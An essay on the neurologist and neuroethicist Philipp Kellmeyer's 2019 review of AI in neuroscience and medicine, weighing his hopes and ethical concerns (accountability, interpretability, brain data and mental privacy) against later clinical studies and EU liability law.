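# Philipp Kellmeyer on the opportunities and ethical challenges of AI in neuroscience and medicine

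## Kellmeyer's work and the medical uses of machine learning

Philipp Kellmeyer is a German neurologist and neuroethicist who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) in brain research and in the care of people with neurological and psychiatric illness. Neuroethics is the ethics of brain research and the technologies that come out of it. Kellmeyer studied medicine in Heidelberg and Zurich and took an M.Phil. in experimental psychology at Cambridge. At the University Medical Center Freiburg he worked on brain-computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into commands for a computer or machine, aiming to restore communication to severely paralysed patients. He has led a laboratory there since 2019, now named the Human-Technology Interaction Lab. He also belonged to the "Responsible Artificial Intelligence" research group at the Freiburg Institute for Advanced Studies until 2021,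 starting in 2018 according to the University of Mannheim's *Jun.-Prof. Dr. Philipp Kellmeyer, M.Phil* or in 2019 according to the University of Freiburg's *Prof. Dr. Philipp Kellmeyer*. Since September 2023 he has been junior professor for Responsible AI and Digital Health in Mannheim.

Kellmeyer surveyed the field in *Artificial Intelligence in Basic and Clinical Neuroscience* (2019), a short article in the journal Neuroforum. It is a narrative review, so he chose the literature by judgement and presents no new data. The article describes the technology, then its uses in research and medicine, and then ethical problems under five headings: shared agency between person and machine, accountability, brain data and mental privacy, bias, and governance. It ends with a call for more ethics teaching, followed by a glossary. Kellmeyer says that his treatment of the ethical issues is not complete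 and offers only "my own subjective view". The article is therefore good evidence of what a practising neurologist hoped for and worried about in 2019, but judging whether the hopes were sound requires other evidence, most of it more recent. Kellmeyer knew that he was writing in a period of hype, and he notes that the consultancy Gartner had just placed deep neural networks at the "peak of inflated expectations".

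### How the software learns

In a 2016 essay for The Neuroethics Blog, Kellmeyer gave a working definition of machine learning as software that learns from experience and is good at extracting knowledge from data and making predictions. Suppose developers want a program that finds tumours in brain scans. They collect scans on which radiologists have already outlined the tumours. The program produces its own outline for each scan, calculates how far it is from the radiologist's, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. Over many rounds, it learns from these corrections rather than from a written rule for what a tumour looks like. The developers then test it on scans they didn't use in training.

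Deep learning does this with artificial neural networks of many layers. Each unit in such a network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training changes the weights w and the offset b. In a network for images, units in the early layers tend to respond to simple patterns such as edges, and units in later layers to combinations of these. In his glossary, Kellmeyer describes deep networks as having dozens to hundreds of layers, though no fixed number separates them from shallow ones.

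Much of the image analysis in the article relies on convolutional networks, which the glossary describes incorrectly. Kellmeyer writes that each node in one layer of such a network connects to all nodes in the next, but that describes a fully connected layer. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so a single fully connected unit needs 65,536 weights, and a layer with as many units as pixels needs about 4.3 billion. A unit in a convolutional layer receives input only from a small patch, say 3 by 3 pixels, and all the units that detect the same pattern share the same nine weights. This is equivalent to sliding one small filter across the whole image. The network therefore needs far fewer examples to learn from, and it can detect a pattern anywhere in the image, which is useful when a tumour may be anywhere in the brain. Many convolutional networks do end in one or two fully connected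 layers, which turn the detected features into the final output. The same method works on electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes, where the filter slides along time.

Kellmeyer attributes the recent progress to five components: devices that collect data everywhere, including public cameras, phones and hospital devices; servers, mostly in the cloud, that store the data; graphics processors, chips that carry out many calculations at once; machine learning, above all deep learning; and user interfaces that respond to the person using them. Several of the ethical questions in the article, including those about technology companies' interest in brain data, arise more from collecting and storing data than from machine learning.

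The article's main illustration is a brain-computer interface that uses these components in sequence. Electrodes inside the skull record the brain's electrical activity, and a connection carries these large recordings to a computer. A graphics processor runs a deep network that has learned to match patterns of activity to intended commands. The network's output drives a user interface through which a paralysed person could communicate. Kellmeyer presents this as a diagram of how the parts fit together and reports no patient who used it.

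### Existing uses and hoped-for ones

Most of the basic research Kellmeyer describes is already under way. Researchers use deep networks to classify microscope images of tissue and to segment tumours in MRI scans, which means deciding whether each point of the image belongs to the tumour. They also decode EEG, for instance to steer a robot or to sort recordings into normal and pathological. A newer technique produces artificial EEG by training one network to generate recordings and another to distinguish them from real ones, until the second no longer can. Researchers can then add the synthetic recordings to a training set that is too small. Kellmeyer has ties to some of this work. Robin Schirrmeister, first author of the main EEG study in the article, is a Freiburg computer scientist whom Kellmeyer thanks in the 2016 essay.

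Kellmeyer describes the clinical applications of machine learning as possibilities, using the phrase "could be used". In diagnosis, these are telling healthy from diseased brain images, outlining tumours, and identifying and subdividing neurodegenerative movement disorders from scans that follow a tracer substance. In prediction, he names the onset of dementia, the risk of epileptic seizures (from electrodes implanted on the cortex) and the fluctuation of symptoms in Parkinson's disease (from electrodes deep in the brain). In therapy, he expects machine learning to help with designing targeted drugs, such as antibody-based ones for multiple sclerosis, and with closed-loop devices, which measure brain activity and adjust to it. Such a device might detect an impending seizure and stimulate the brain to stop it. Kellmeyer lists tumour segmentation as both an existing research method and a possible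 clinical tool. It can be both because a program can perform well on a research dataset for years before any hospital relies on it.

In the 2016 essay, Kellmeyer wrote that most applications served one of three purposes: separating healthy from diseased tissue in images, telling variants of a condition apart (such as typical and atypical Parkinson's syndromes), and predicting how a condition will turn out. His examples of prediction concerned people who were already ill, and included how well language recovers after a stroke, how psychosis develops, and whether depression persists. He added that clinics did not yet use these tools routinely. By 2019 he had added therapy to the list and extended prediction to dementia in people who do not yet have it.

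That shift matters because the usefulness of a test depends on how common the condition is among the people who take it. Take 1,000 people of whom 50 will develop a disease. A test has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 90% of those who will fall ill, and 90% specificity, so it clears 90% of those who will not. It correctly flags 45 people. It also flags 95 of the 950 who will stay healthy. Of the 140 people with a positive result, only 45, or about 32%, are true cases. The general formula for this share, the positive predictive value, is

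(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

If a specialist clinic gives the same test to 1,000 patients, 500 of whom have the disease, the test flags 450 correctly and 50 wrongly, and its predictive value rises to 90%. Diagnosis often takes place in settings like this, because doctors have referred the patients for their symptoms, while prediction in the general population covers people among whom the disease is rarer. A doctor can also check a doubtful diagnosis with another examination, whereas a wrong forecast of dementia may stand for years before anyone can refute it.

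### Delirium at Mount Sinai

The same arithmetic applies in practice to screening for delirium, a sudden state of confusion that hospital staff often miss. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in daily use at the Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. It calculates a risk score for every patient aged 60 or over on medical and surgical wards outside intensive care. The inputs include laboratory values, vital signs and a score that a second program derives from the wording of nurses' and doctors' notes. The model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, rather than a deep learning system. The ward list highlights high-risk patients, and a specialist team examines them first, using a standard bedside assessment. In live use the model had 83% sensitivity and 90% specificity, but only 19% of the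 patients it flagged had delirium. A hospital can accept these false alarms because each leads to just one unnecessary assessment, but a false alarm about future dementia would do the patient much more harm.

Friedman and colleagues compared 13 months before any version of the model was in use (March 2018 to March 2019) with 13 months after the current version went live (March 2023 to March 2024). The median monthly share of assessments that found delirium rose from 4.42% to 17.17%. Part of this rise came from a change in how the team worked. It assessed all eligible patients once in the earlier period but went first to those at high risk in the later one, which would raise the share with any model better than chance. The number of cases is more informative, because it rose even though the team assessed fewer admissions. The team found delirium in 184 of 3,992 assessed admissions in the earlier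 period and in 519 of 3,031 in the later one.

It is harder to say how much of this the model caused. The two periods were four years apart, there was no comparison hospital, and the later patients were sicker and stayed almost twice as long (a median of 13.1 days against 6.8). Nobody has yet validated the model at an outside hospital. The reported sensitivity of 83% may also be too high. The 519 cases are 2.6% of the 19,615 admissions in the live test, and the reported predictive value fits that share closely, which suggests that unassessed patients were counted as free of delirium. If so, the true sensitivity is probably lower, because delirium in an unflagged patient was unlikely to be detected.

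Mount Sinai overstated the results in its press release, *AI Model Improves Delirium Prediction*. The number of identified cases did not quite triple, but the hospital claimed a 400 percent increase. It also claimed safer prescribing through reduced use of risky drugs, but the share of patients who received benzodiazepines, sedatives that can bring on delirium, rose from 21.3% to 44.6%. The median daily dose among those who received them fell from 1.60 to 0.93 milligrams in diazepam equivalents. Friedman and colleagues suggest that sicker patients needed the drugs more often while staff tried to keep doses low, but they call this explanation speculative. They did not report whether patients recovered better or died less often.

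### Dementia and speech

Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care*, report a randomised trial in which a machine learning program did not increase diagnoses when used alone. The trial covered nine clinics in Indianapolis and 5,325 patients aged 65 or over. Three clinics continued with usual care, three used the program, which searches health records for signs of undetected dementia and alerts the doctor, and three combined the program with a ten-question patient form. Within a year, doctors recorded a new diagnosis of dementia or mild cognitive impairment in 12.4% of patients under usual care, 10.3% with the program alone and 15.4% with the combination. The lower rate with the program alone could be due to chance. The combination raised the odds of a diagnosis by 31% (95% confidence interval 5% to 64%).

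The trial cannot establish that combining AI with patient involvement produced this result. No clinic used the form alone, so the program may have contributed nothing, and only about one in five patients in the combined group completed the form. Boustani and colleagues suspect that the form made doctors trust the program's results more. The program had been at least 80% accurate in earlier validation, but its alerts did not lead to more diagnoses when doctors received them without the form.

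The brain-computer interface is the part of the 2019 article that has held up best. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Their system closely resembles Kellmeyer's diagram. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech, and wires through the skin carry the signals to computers on a cart. Every 80 milliseconds, a deep network estimates which speech sound the man is attempting. Other software assembles the sounds into words on a screen, where he can correct them with his eyes or with a cursor he controls through the implant. A synthetic copy of his former voice can read the sentence aloud.

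He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He communicated at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with about six using his previous head-operated mouse, and rated 92% of about 183,000 sentences as at least mostly correct. Just over half were entirely correct without editing. When he repeated sentences shown on a screen, more than 99% of words were correct, but Card and colleagues acknowledge that free conversation did not consistently reach that level. They studied only one person, whose carers needed about 20 minutes each day to connect the equipment, and he could not take it out of the house. In September 2026, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Gehirn-Computer-Schnittstelle ermöglicht Gelähmten Sprache und Gestik* (2026) reported on a different implant, which lies on the surface of the brain. Several severely impaired people used it to produce text and to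 move the body of a digital avatar.

### Language models in neurology

The speech interface also uses a large language model, a technology the 2019 article does not mention. Such a model is a network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. After the man finishes a sentence, it helps to choose the most plausible of several candidate wordings. Elsewhere in neurology, these models are used mainly on questions, case descriptions and medical notes. Wunsch and Hier (2026), in *Large language models for neurology*, reviewed 31 recent core publications. OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly answered 82% of 1,956 questions in the style of the US specialist examination, compared with 66% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Results with actual patients were weaker. In 28 anonymised cases, neurologists reached the right diagnosis in 75%, GPT-3.5 in 54% and Google's Gemini in 46%.

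GPT-4 also had difficulty distinguishing epileptic seizures from functional ones, which resemble them but have a different cause. Using patients' own descriptions in 41 cases, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the two groups) of 57%, and 64% once the researchers had shown it one worked example. Three experienced neurologists averaged 71%. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and their scores are little evidence of what current ones can do. The weaknesses in study design are less likely to become outdated. Wunsch and Hier point to small samples, invented or retrospective cases, and very few tests during real consultations.

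Language models are now also used for paperwork, which Kellmeyer's list of images, signals and drugs did not include. Software can record a consultation and draft the history, findings and plan for the doctor to check. In one pilot study, 10 of 13 neurology providers said that it made them more efficient, which is encouraging but based on the impressions of a small group. Wunsch and Hier stress that a language model depends on what the clinician has observed and written down. If the neurologist overlooks a weak reflex at the bedside, the model cannot take it into account.

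## Who answers for an AI system's errors, and must it be explainable?

When an AI system contributes to a mistake that harms someone, somebody has to account for it and perhaps pay. Kellmeyer explores this problem through a hypothetical patient, Maria, who is 45 and has severe paralysis of her arms and legs. She uses an implanted brain-computer interface to direct a service robot to bring her a cup of tea. The robot can choose its own path through the room and how to grip the cup. On the way, it spills the hot tea and burns Maria or someone else.

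Kellmeyer describes this as shared agency, in which Maria sets the goal, the robot works out the movements, and the action needs both. Nobody has to decide how much of the action belongs to each of them until the tea spills.

Kellmeyer urges readers to distinguish responsibility from accountability, but he never defines the difference. He writes that both ascribe some kind of causal agency to a person. In his more helpful examples, Margret is responsible for writing a letter to the president, while a police officer is accountable for explaining the use of a service weapon. Going by these examples, responsibility concerns who did something, and accountability concerns who owes others an explanation. Kellmeyer uses the term "accountability gap", from a 2016 paper he wrote with colleagues on closed-loop devices, for cases where a person and an AI system act together and nobody can clearly say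 who must answer for the result.

In his 2016 essay, Kellmeyer gave the example of a program that helps radiologists make diagnoses. He saw no profound conflict as long as the program only assists and the clinician keeps authority over the decision. He saw a gap in accountability once the clinic hands decisions to the system "to any degree whatsoever". If a grave error then leads to a wrong diagnosis, those who might be to blame include the software engineer, the company and the regulator that allowed the program into the clinic.

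In practice, it is hard to tell whether a program is assisting with a decision or making it. The delirium model at Mount Sinai prescribes no treatment, but its scores determine whom the specialist team examines first. If the team never reaches a patient with a low score, no specialist has judged whether that patient has delirium. Doctors may also defer to a program while formally keeping the decision. *Operationalizing AI ethics in medicine* (Lopez-Ramos, Pluktaite and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with 20 staff of a European project developing decision support for stroke care. One participant had overruled a tool because its advice went against "my feeling about the patient", but another imagined an inexperienced doctor who feeds all the data into the AI and never learns to judge alone.

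Kellmeyer's 2019 account also combines two problems, shared action and opacity. Engineers might reconstruct the spill completely and find that the software mistook Maria's intention to hold the cup for an intention to let go. Someone would still have to decide whether the implant's maker, the robot's maker or the hospital must answer for the spill. Conversely, a radiologist who checks an opaque program's result and signs the report can answer for the diagnosis without knowing how the program reached its result.

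### The argument for interpretability

Kellmeyer makes his case for interpretability in a few sentences. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. AI systems that share decisions with people will sometimes fail and cause harm.
2. A fair judgement about blame requires knowing why the system failed.
3. Deep networks do not show why they produce a particular output.
4. Interpretability is therefore an "indispensable prerequisite" for understanding such cases ethically and for settling them in law.

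Failures are almost certain, since even the successful speech implant made errors. Engineers can read every weight in a trained deep network, but what it has learned is spread across all its connections, as Kellmeyer explains in his glossary, whereas a computer's working memory keeps each item in a definite place. The resulting difficulty of explaining the network's outputs is called the "black box" problem. Kellmeyer noted in 2019 that many computer scientists were working on it but none had found a general solution. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, still describe the most accurate medical models as opaque.

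The conclusion is not entirely clear, because the argument about blame requires understanding how a system reached its result, and the glossary's definition of interpretability requires less than that. It defines interpretability as the ability to interpret a model's results correctly, including the classes or features it has picked out. A radiologist may correctly read a highlighted area as a possible tumour without knowing why the program marked it.

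Kellmeyer took a stricter position in an interview from about 2018, Gesundheitsindustrie BW's *Using neuromedical artificial intelligence responsibly*. He proposed a European alternative to the "disruptive" AI of Silicon Valley and the "dystopian" AI that he saw in the surveillance of Chinese citizens, which would mean "only using AI systems when one understands them". He gave the example of an MRI scan, which contains more than 5,000 shades of grey. The display reduces these to fewer than 100 because people could not tell them all apart. An algorithm could use all the shades and perhaps reach a completely different result, and doctors, he said, would have to trust it blindly.

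They would not have to trust the program entirely blindly. If it reports a tumour that no radiologist can see, a tissue sample or a later scan can show whether it was right, and after several hundred such cases the hospital would know how reliable these findings are. A strict rule would sacrifice the program's ability to detect something people cannot, which is why it is useful here.

### Compensation without an explanation

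Courts can often award compensation without knowing why a system failed. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the old rules. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly counts software as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release.

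Several of the rules make proof easier. Once an injured person has presented a plausible claim, the manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence on request, within limits that protect trade secrets. If it fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. The recitals, or explanatory preamble, give machine learning as an example of such complexity. Claimants do not have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics or how these make causation harder to establish.

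Suppose the robot spills something and burns a visitor. The visitor would not need to find out whether the brain decoder or the robot's own planning had failed. A court might treat the spill as an obvious malfunction, or accept that the case is too complex for the usual standard of proof. If two companies supplied defective parts and are both liable, the visitor can claim the full amount from either, and neither can reduce it by pointing to something Maria did. If Maria herself is burned, a court may reduce her compensation only if she was also at fault.

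In 2019 Kellmeyer wrote that law and ethics had no effective norms for assigning responsibility when black-box systems fail. That is now much less true for injuries caused by commercial products in the EU. One remaining gap is that manufacturers can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. This might be easier to argue for an opaque system, but manufacturers can often find out through testing that a system fails, even if they can't tell why.

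Diagnostic programs raise a further difficulty because a court has to ask whether the product offered the safety that people are entitled to expect. A program with 90% sensitivity misses one case in ten even when it performs as promised, so a patient whose disease it missed may struggle to show that it was defective. National law still governs claims against a negligent doctor or hospital. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal. Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Later in October 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back.

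Accountability involves more than compensation. Kellmeyer's police officer owes an explanation, which a payment does not provide. Maria would also want to know whether the robot is safe to use tomorrow, which is hard to judge without some idea of what went wrong. Interpretability matters a good deal for these purposes, but it is not a precondition for settling legal claims.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

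Doctors have often used treatments before understanding them. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. They have also sometimes harmed patients by relying on convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would prevent a recurrence. Clinical trials showed that this was false.

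Several ethicists draw on this history to argue that accuracy should come before explanation. They say that where medicine knows little about causes, careful testing is a better guide than a plausible account of how something works. Choosing a less accurate program because it is easier to understand means missing more disease or sending more healthy people for unnecessary tests. Doctors' judgement is often opaque too. An experienced clinician may adjust a treatment for an unusual patient without being able to say exactly why.

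A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was correct for the hospital records, because doctors usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. But a hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma in danger. Supporters of interpretability conclude that people must be able to inspect a model, while those who put accuracy first conclude that hospitals should use a model only for the exact task on which researchers have tested it. More testing on the same records would not have exposed the danger, so either remedy requires someone who understands how the data came about, though not necessarily every step inside the network.

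The comparison with medicines is also a reason not to adopt AI hastily. New drugs normally go through randomised trials that measure what happens to patients. Accuracy on old records is much weaker evidence, as the dementia program in Indianapolis showed. Test results can also go out of date. One participant told Lopez-Ramos and colleagues that a hospital's patients change as economic conditions change, so someone has to notice when a model needs retraining.

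A clinician in the same workshops said their team had a machine learning model that detected cases of cerebral palsy in infants that doctors missed. The team did not use it, partly to prevent misuse of a tool they could not explain and partly because they expected it to fail medical device approval. The clinician thought it unethical to miss those cases. This is one person's account, with no figures for how many infants the model would have helped or how many healthy ones it would have flagged. But it shows that withholding an opaque system can also harm patients, a risk that Kellmeyer's rule of using only what one understands leaves out.

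How well a doctor needs to understand an AI system may depend on how much the system decides. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, found a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. Kellmeyer drew a similar distinction in 2016 between assisting a clinician and taking over the decision. A closed-loop implant that stimulates the brain within moments of detecting a seizure leaves no time for a doctor to step in, which strengthens the case for understanding it beforehand.

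### What explanations offer clinicians

Developers often try to open the black box with explainability methods, which produce a reason or visual aid for a particular output. One widely used method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs. Take an invented delirium model with two inputs, low sodium and confused speech. It gives a risk of 5% when neither is present, 9% with low sodium alone, 15% with confused speech alone and 25% with both. Low sodium adds 4 percentage points if one counts it first and 10 if one counts it second. SHAP takes the average:

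½ × [(9 − 5) + (25 − 15)] = 7 percentage points

Confused speech accounts for the other 13 percentage points of the rise from 5% to 25%. A doctor can use these shares to spot an input that affects the estimate but should not, such as the hospital's name. But the shares cannot show that low sodium caused the delirium or that correcting it would help. With dozens of inputs, software usually has to approximate the shares, which adds another source of error.

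Barbosa and colleagues expect such methods to help doctors detect bias and false correlations. They also warn that an explanation may not match what the model did, may overload the doctor with information, and may mislead. Their review gives little reason to assume that explanations improve decisions. In one example, a language model at a Chinese hospital raised diagnostic accuracy for Alzheimer's disease by 6% and shortened assessments by an average of 37 minutes. Those gains came from using AI, and it is unclear whether explaining its output added to them. To find out, researchers would have to compare the decisions clinicians make when given the same predictions, some of them wrong, with and without explanations. Barbosa and colleagues also summarise an earlier review of more than 70 studies, which identified a lack of real-world validation.

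### From understanding to trust

Kellmeyer has since given explanations a more modest role. In *Partizipative Ansätze in der Entwicklung von KI-Anwendungen in der Medizin*, Heizmann, Gleim and Kellmeyer (2025) argue that reliability, meaning consistently good performance, is necessary but not sufficient for trust. People also need expectations about fairness, who is responsible and how the system deals with uncertainty, and developers can establish these only by talking to the people affected. Explanations build less trust when developers add them without asking what users need to know. A nurse deciding whether to check on a patient may learn more from a warning that the model performs poorly after surgery than from a chart of 40 weighted inputs.

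The claim that trust requires reliability makes sense as a claim about when trust is justified, but it is wrong as a description of human psychology, because people often trust unreliable systems. Heizmann and colleagues base their point about explanations on earlier literature and did not test it themselves.

This differs considerably from 2019, when Kellmeyer presented interpretability as something society needs before it can judge failures at all. The 2025 paper treats explanations as one means among several and has those involved agree in advance, through workshops, on who will answer for which malfunction. Such an agreement could reduce the accountability gap even if nobody can fully reconstruct what the network did. Heizmann and colleagues do not declare opaque systems acceptable, and they still warn that opacity, along with developers' commercial interests, makes independent quality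 checks harder.

### Oversight and "digital parenting"

One of Kellmeyer's earliest proposals, in the 2016 essay, was that regulators should be involved in proportion to how autonomously a system behaves and how much harm it could do. Both can be judged largely without looking inside the system. A program that sorts a ward list would need less scrutiny than an implant that stimulates the brain on its own. Kellmeyer offered no scale for measuring autonomy or harm, and formal autonomy can be a poor measure of influence, because a program that only gives advice effectively makes the decision if the doctor always follows it.

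He also suggested that regulators consider a specialised commission for new medical uses of machine learning, with experts in clinical medicine, data and computer science, engineering and medical ethics. In *Responsible Algorithmics*, a conference poster from the same year, he warned that inscrutable algorithms and weaker human accountability could create regulatory gaps. He also criticised "expertocracy", meaning regulation by experts behind closed doors. His proposed commission would be open to the same criticism unless it worked in public or included patients.

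The most hopeful of the proposals was "digital parenting". Kellmeyer thought that responsible, professionally trained people might teach intelligent systems to behave ethically and so protect them against misuse. He was hopeful because machine learning systems can learn from examples. He argued that fixed rules would probably cope badly with uncertainty and moral conflict and would not improve with experience, whereas a learning system might improve with suitable data. He cited no experiment in which this had worked.

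Kellmeyer's own example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, counts against the proposal. Twitter users, apparently acting together, taught it to post racist and sexist messages. Bad teachers can exploit the same ability to learn that good teachers would use to improve a system, and well-meaning ones can pass on prejudices they do not notice. The proposal also suits a chatbot better than most of the devices Kellmeyer writes about, since a seizure detector, for example, has little conduct to improve beyond stimulating at the right moment. Parents often have to answer for what their children do, but Kellmeyer did not say whether the people who train an AI system should answer for it in the same way.

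## Protecting brain data and mental privacy

A medical AI system can harm someone even when it makes no mistake, by revealing something the person wanted to keep private. Kellmeyer worries mainly about this happening with brain data, such as MRI images and EEG recordings, which describe the brain's structure or function. Misusing such data could threaten mental privacy, the protection of a person's mental processes from access by others.

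### What brain data can reveal

In 2019 Kellmeyer thought that reading thoughts would "remain elusive for the time being". Electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined activity of huge numbers of nerve cells, blurred by the skull. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow, which lag several seconds behind nerve-cell activity. But he expected deep learning to extract more information from the same signals, and better sensors, such as electrode grids on the cortex, to supply richer signals.

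Implants have since come somewhat closer to reading thoughts. The man with ALS described earlier had to try to speak before his implant could produce text. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz and colleagues (2025) asked four people with implanted electrodes to imagine sentences without trying to say them. The system decoded these sentences from a vocabulary of 125,000 words with up to 74% accuracy. It also picked up some words that nobody had asked the participants to imagine, such as numbers while they silently counted shapes on a screen. As a safeguard, the team tested a feature that kept decoding locked until the user imagined a password, which the system recognised more than 98% of the time.

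This required surgery and software trained on each participant's own signals, so it is not evidence that a headset could do the same to a stranger. The European research infrastructure EBRAINS makes this limitation less clear in its public *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026), which describes implants as "translating thought into text".

For people without implants, statistical prediction is a more immediate concern. Researchers at Yale trained a model called BrainLM on nearly 80,000 fMRI recordings, about 6,700 hours in total, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2026). In this kind of training, the network learns to fill in hidden parts of each recording, so nobody has to label the data. BrainLM predicted age, anxiety, neuroticism and post-traumatic stress disorder better than other models did. It may still be wrong about many individuals, but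 an insurer or employer might want this information.

As in dementia screening, a high precision figure can mislead because precision depends on how common the condition is among the people tested. *U.S. public perceptions of the sensitivity of brain data* (Huang, Paul and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment that detected alcohol use disorder from public EEG datasets with 96% precision, or positive predictive value. If half of those recordings came from people with the disorder, the same test's precision would be only about 56% in a population in which 5% have it.

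### Individuals and groups

One of two questions Kellmeyer left open in 2019 was whether brain data, combined with location, device data and online behaviour, could expose a person's inner experience or identity in ways not possible before. He had already discussed part of this in *Big Brain Data* (2018), where he warned that combining datasets could identify the person behind a supposedly anonymous recording.

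A few personal details can be enough to identify someone from their medical data. Imagine a city of 400,000 people in 40 equal districts. A record that gives someone's district and sex narrows the search to about 5,000 people, and a year of birth narrows it to about 60. A rare diagnosis could then single out one person. Kibsgaard, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging*, found that demographic details such as age, race, income and location were the main privacy weakness in the information stored alongside brain scans. Scores from neuropsychological tests added minimal risk. Software can also reconstruct an identifiable face from an MRI scan, though researchers can remove the face before sharing the scan.

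It is less clear whether brain data would reveal much more about someone's experience. A headset might register a surge of arousal just as the wearer's phone shows a political video, and someone with both records could infer more than from either alone. In interviews that Huang and colleagues summarise, executives of neurotechnology companies doubted that brain data reveal anything that online behaviour does not. The executives have an obvious interest in thinking so, but their doubt is reasonable for today's consumer EEG, whose signals are weak and full of interference from muscles.

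Kellmeyer's other question was about group privacy, the protection of groups that data analysis can single out even when no individual is named. He imagined an internet company that gives thousands of users EEG caps and collects the recordings on its servers. The company might find that a pattern is common among users with depression. It could then offer worse terms to anyone who shows the pattern, including people who never took part in the original collection. Removing names from the recordings would not prevent this, because the company needs only the pattern.

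A court case in Chile shows that part of this scenario is already real. In The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026), José M. Muñoz describes how Guido Girardi, a physician and former senator, bought an EEG headset from the company Emotiv. The free licence gave Girardi no access to his own recordings but let Emotiv keep them and share them with third parties. Recordings stayed in Emotiv's cloud even after a user deleted their account. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled that the company had violated Girardi's constitutional rights. Muñoz contributed to a brief on Girardi's side, so he is not a neutral observer. The case concerned how Emotiv stored and controlled the data, and gives no evidence that the company had inferred anything about Girardi's mind.

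### Three answers to the problem

Kellmeyer reports three positions on how to protect brain data without choosing between them. Some want the law to treat brain data as a special class, as it does genetic data. The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) justifies extra safeguards by the brain's unique role in thought and personal identity. A more practical argument is that people can decide what to say or type but cannot hold back parts of a brain signal, and a company that stores the raw recording can analyse it again in ten years with better software. A rule that applies from collection onward protects people before anyone knows what the data will reveal.

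A special class for brain data may protect the wrong data. If an insurer learns that someone is depressed, the harm is the same whether the information came from an EEG or from the person's phone. Huang and colleagues mention a headset that recognises silently spoken digits with 92% accuracy from signals between nerves and muscles. A law limited to brain recordings might not cover this headset, even though it could pick up a password. The same law would cover a blurred research scan that reveals nothing sensitive.

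Huang and colleagues found some support for this objection in a survey of 1,450 Americans in December 2017. On a sensitivity scale from 1 to 4, respondents rated the thoughts in their mind at 3.44, a readout of their brainwaves at 3.17, details of their drowsiness at 2.95 and social security numbers at 3.86. They evidently cared more about what others could learn from the data than about which organ it came from. But they may have underrated brainwaves because they did not know what software might extract from them. The sample was also not fully representative of the country.

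Extra protection can also hinder research. In 2026 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed a policy that may restrict access to brain images from the research it funds. Critics quoted in The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH’s proposed human data access policy* (2026) objected that it would cover nearly all NIH-funded research on people, even where there was no meaningful risk that someone could be identified from the data.

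The second position is to create "neurorights", new human rights for the brain and mind. *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*, which Rafael Yuste, Kellmeyer and colleagues published in Nature in 2017, called for such rights. Its four priorities were privacy and consent, agency and identity, the use of technology to enhance people's abilities, and bias. The best reason for neurorights is that consent offers little protection to people who are under pressure to agree. An employee may accept attention monitoring to keep their job. A human right would oblige governments to prevent such pressure, and people could not sign it away in a licence agreement.

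Critics reply that existing rights to privacy and freedom of thought already cover these cases, and that enforcing them would do more good than creating new ones. According to *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, several official bodies see no evident need for new rights, and the Neurorights Foundation has removed its call for them from its website. Robertson, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies*, found neurorights in only 7 of the 51 ethical frameworks they reviewed. Girardi's complaint does not settle the dispute because, although Chile had amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, ordinary data protection law also deals with vague consent and access to one's own data.

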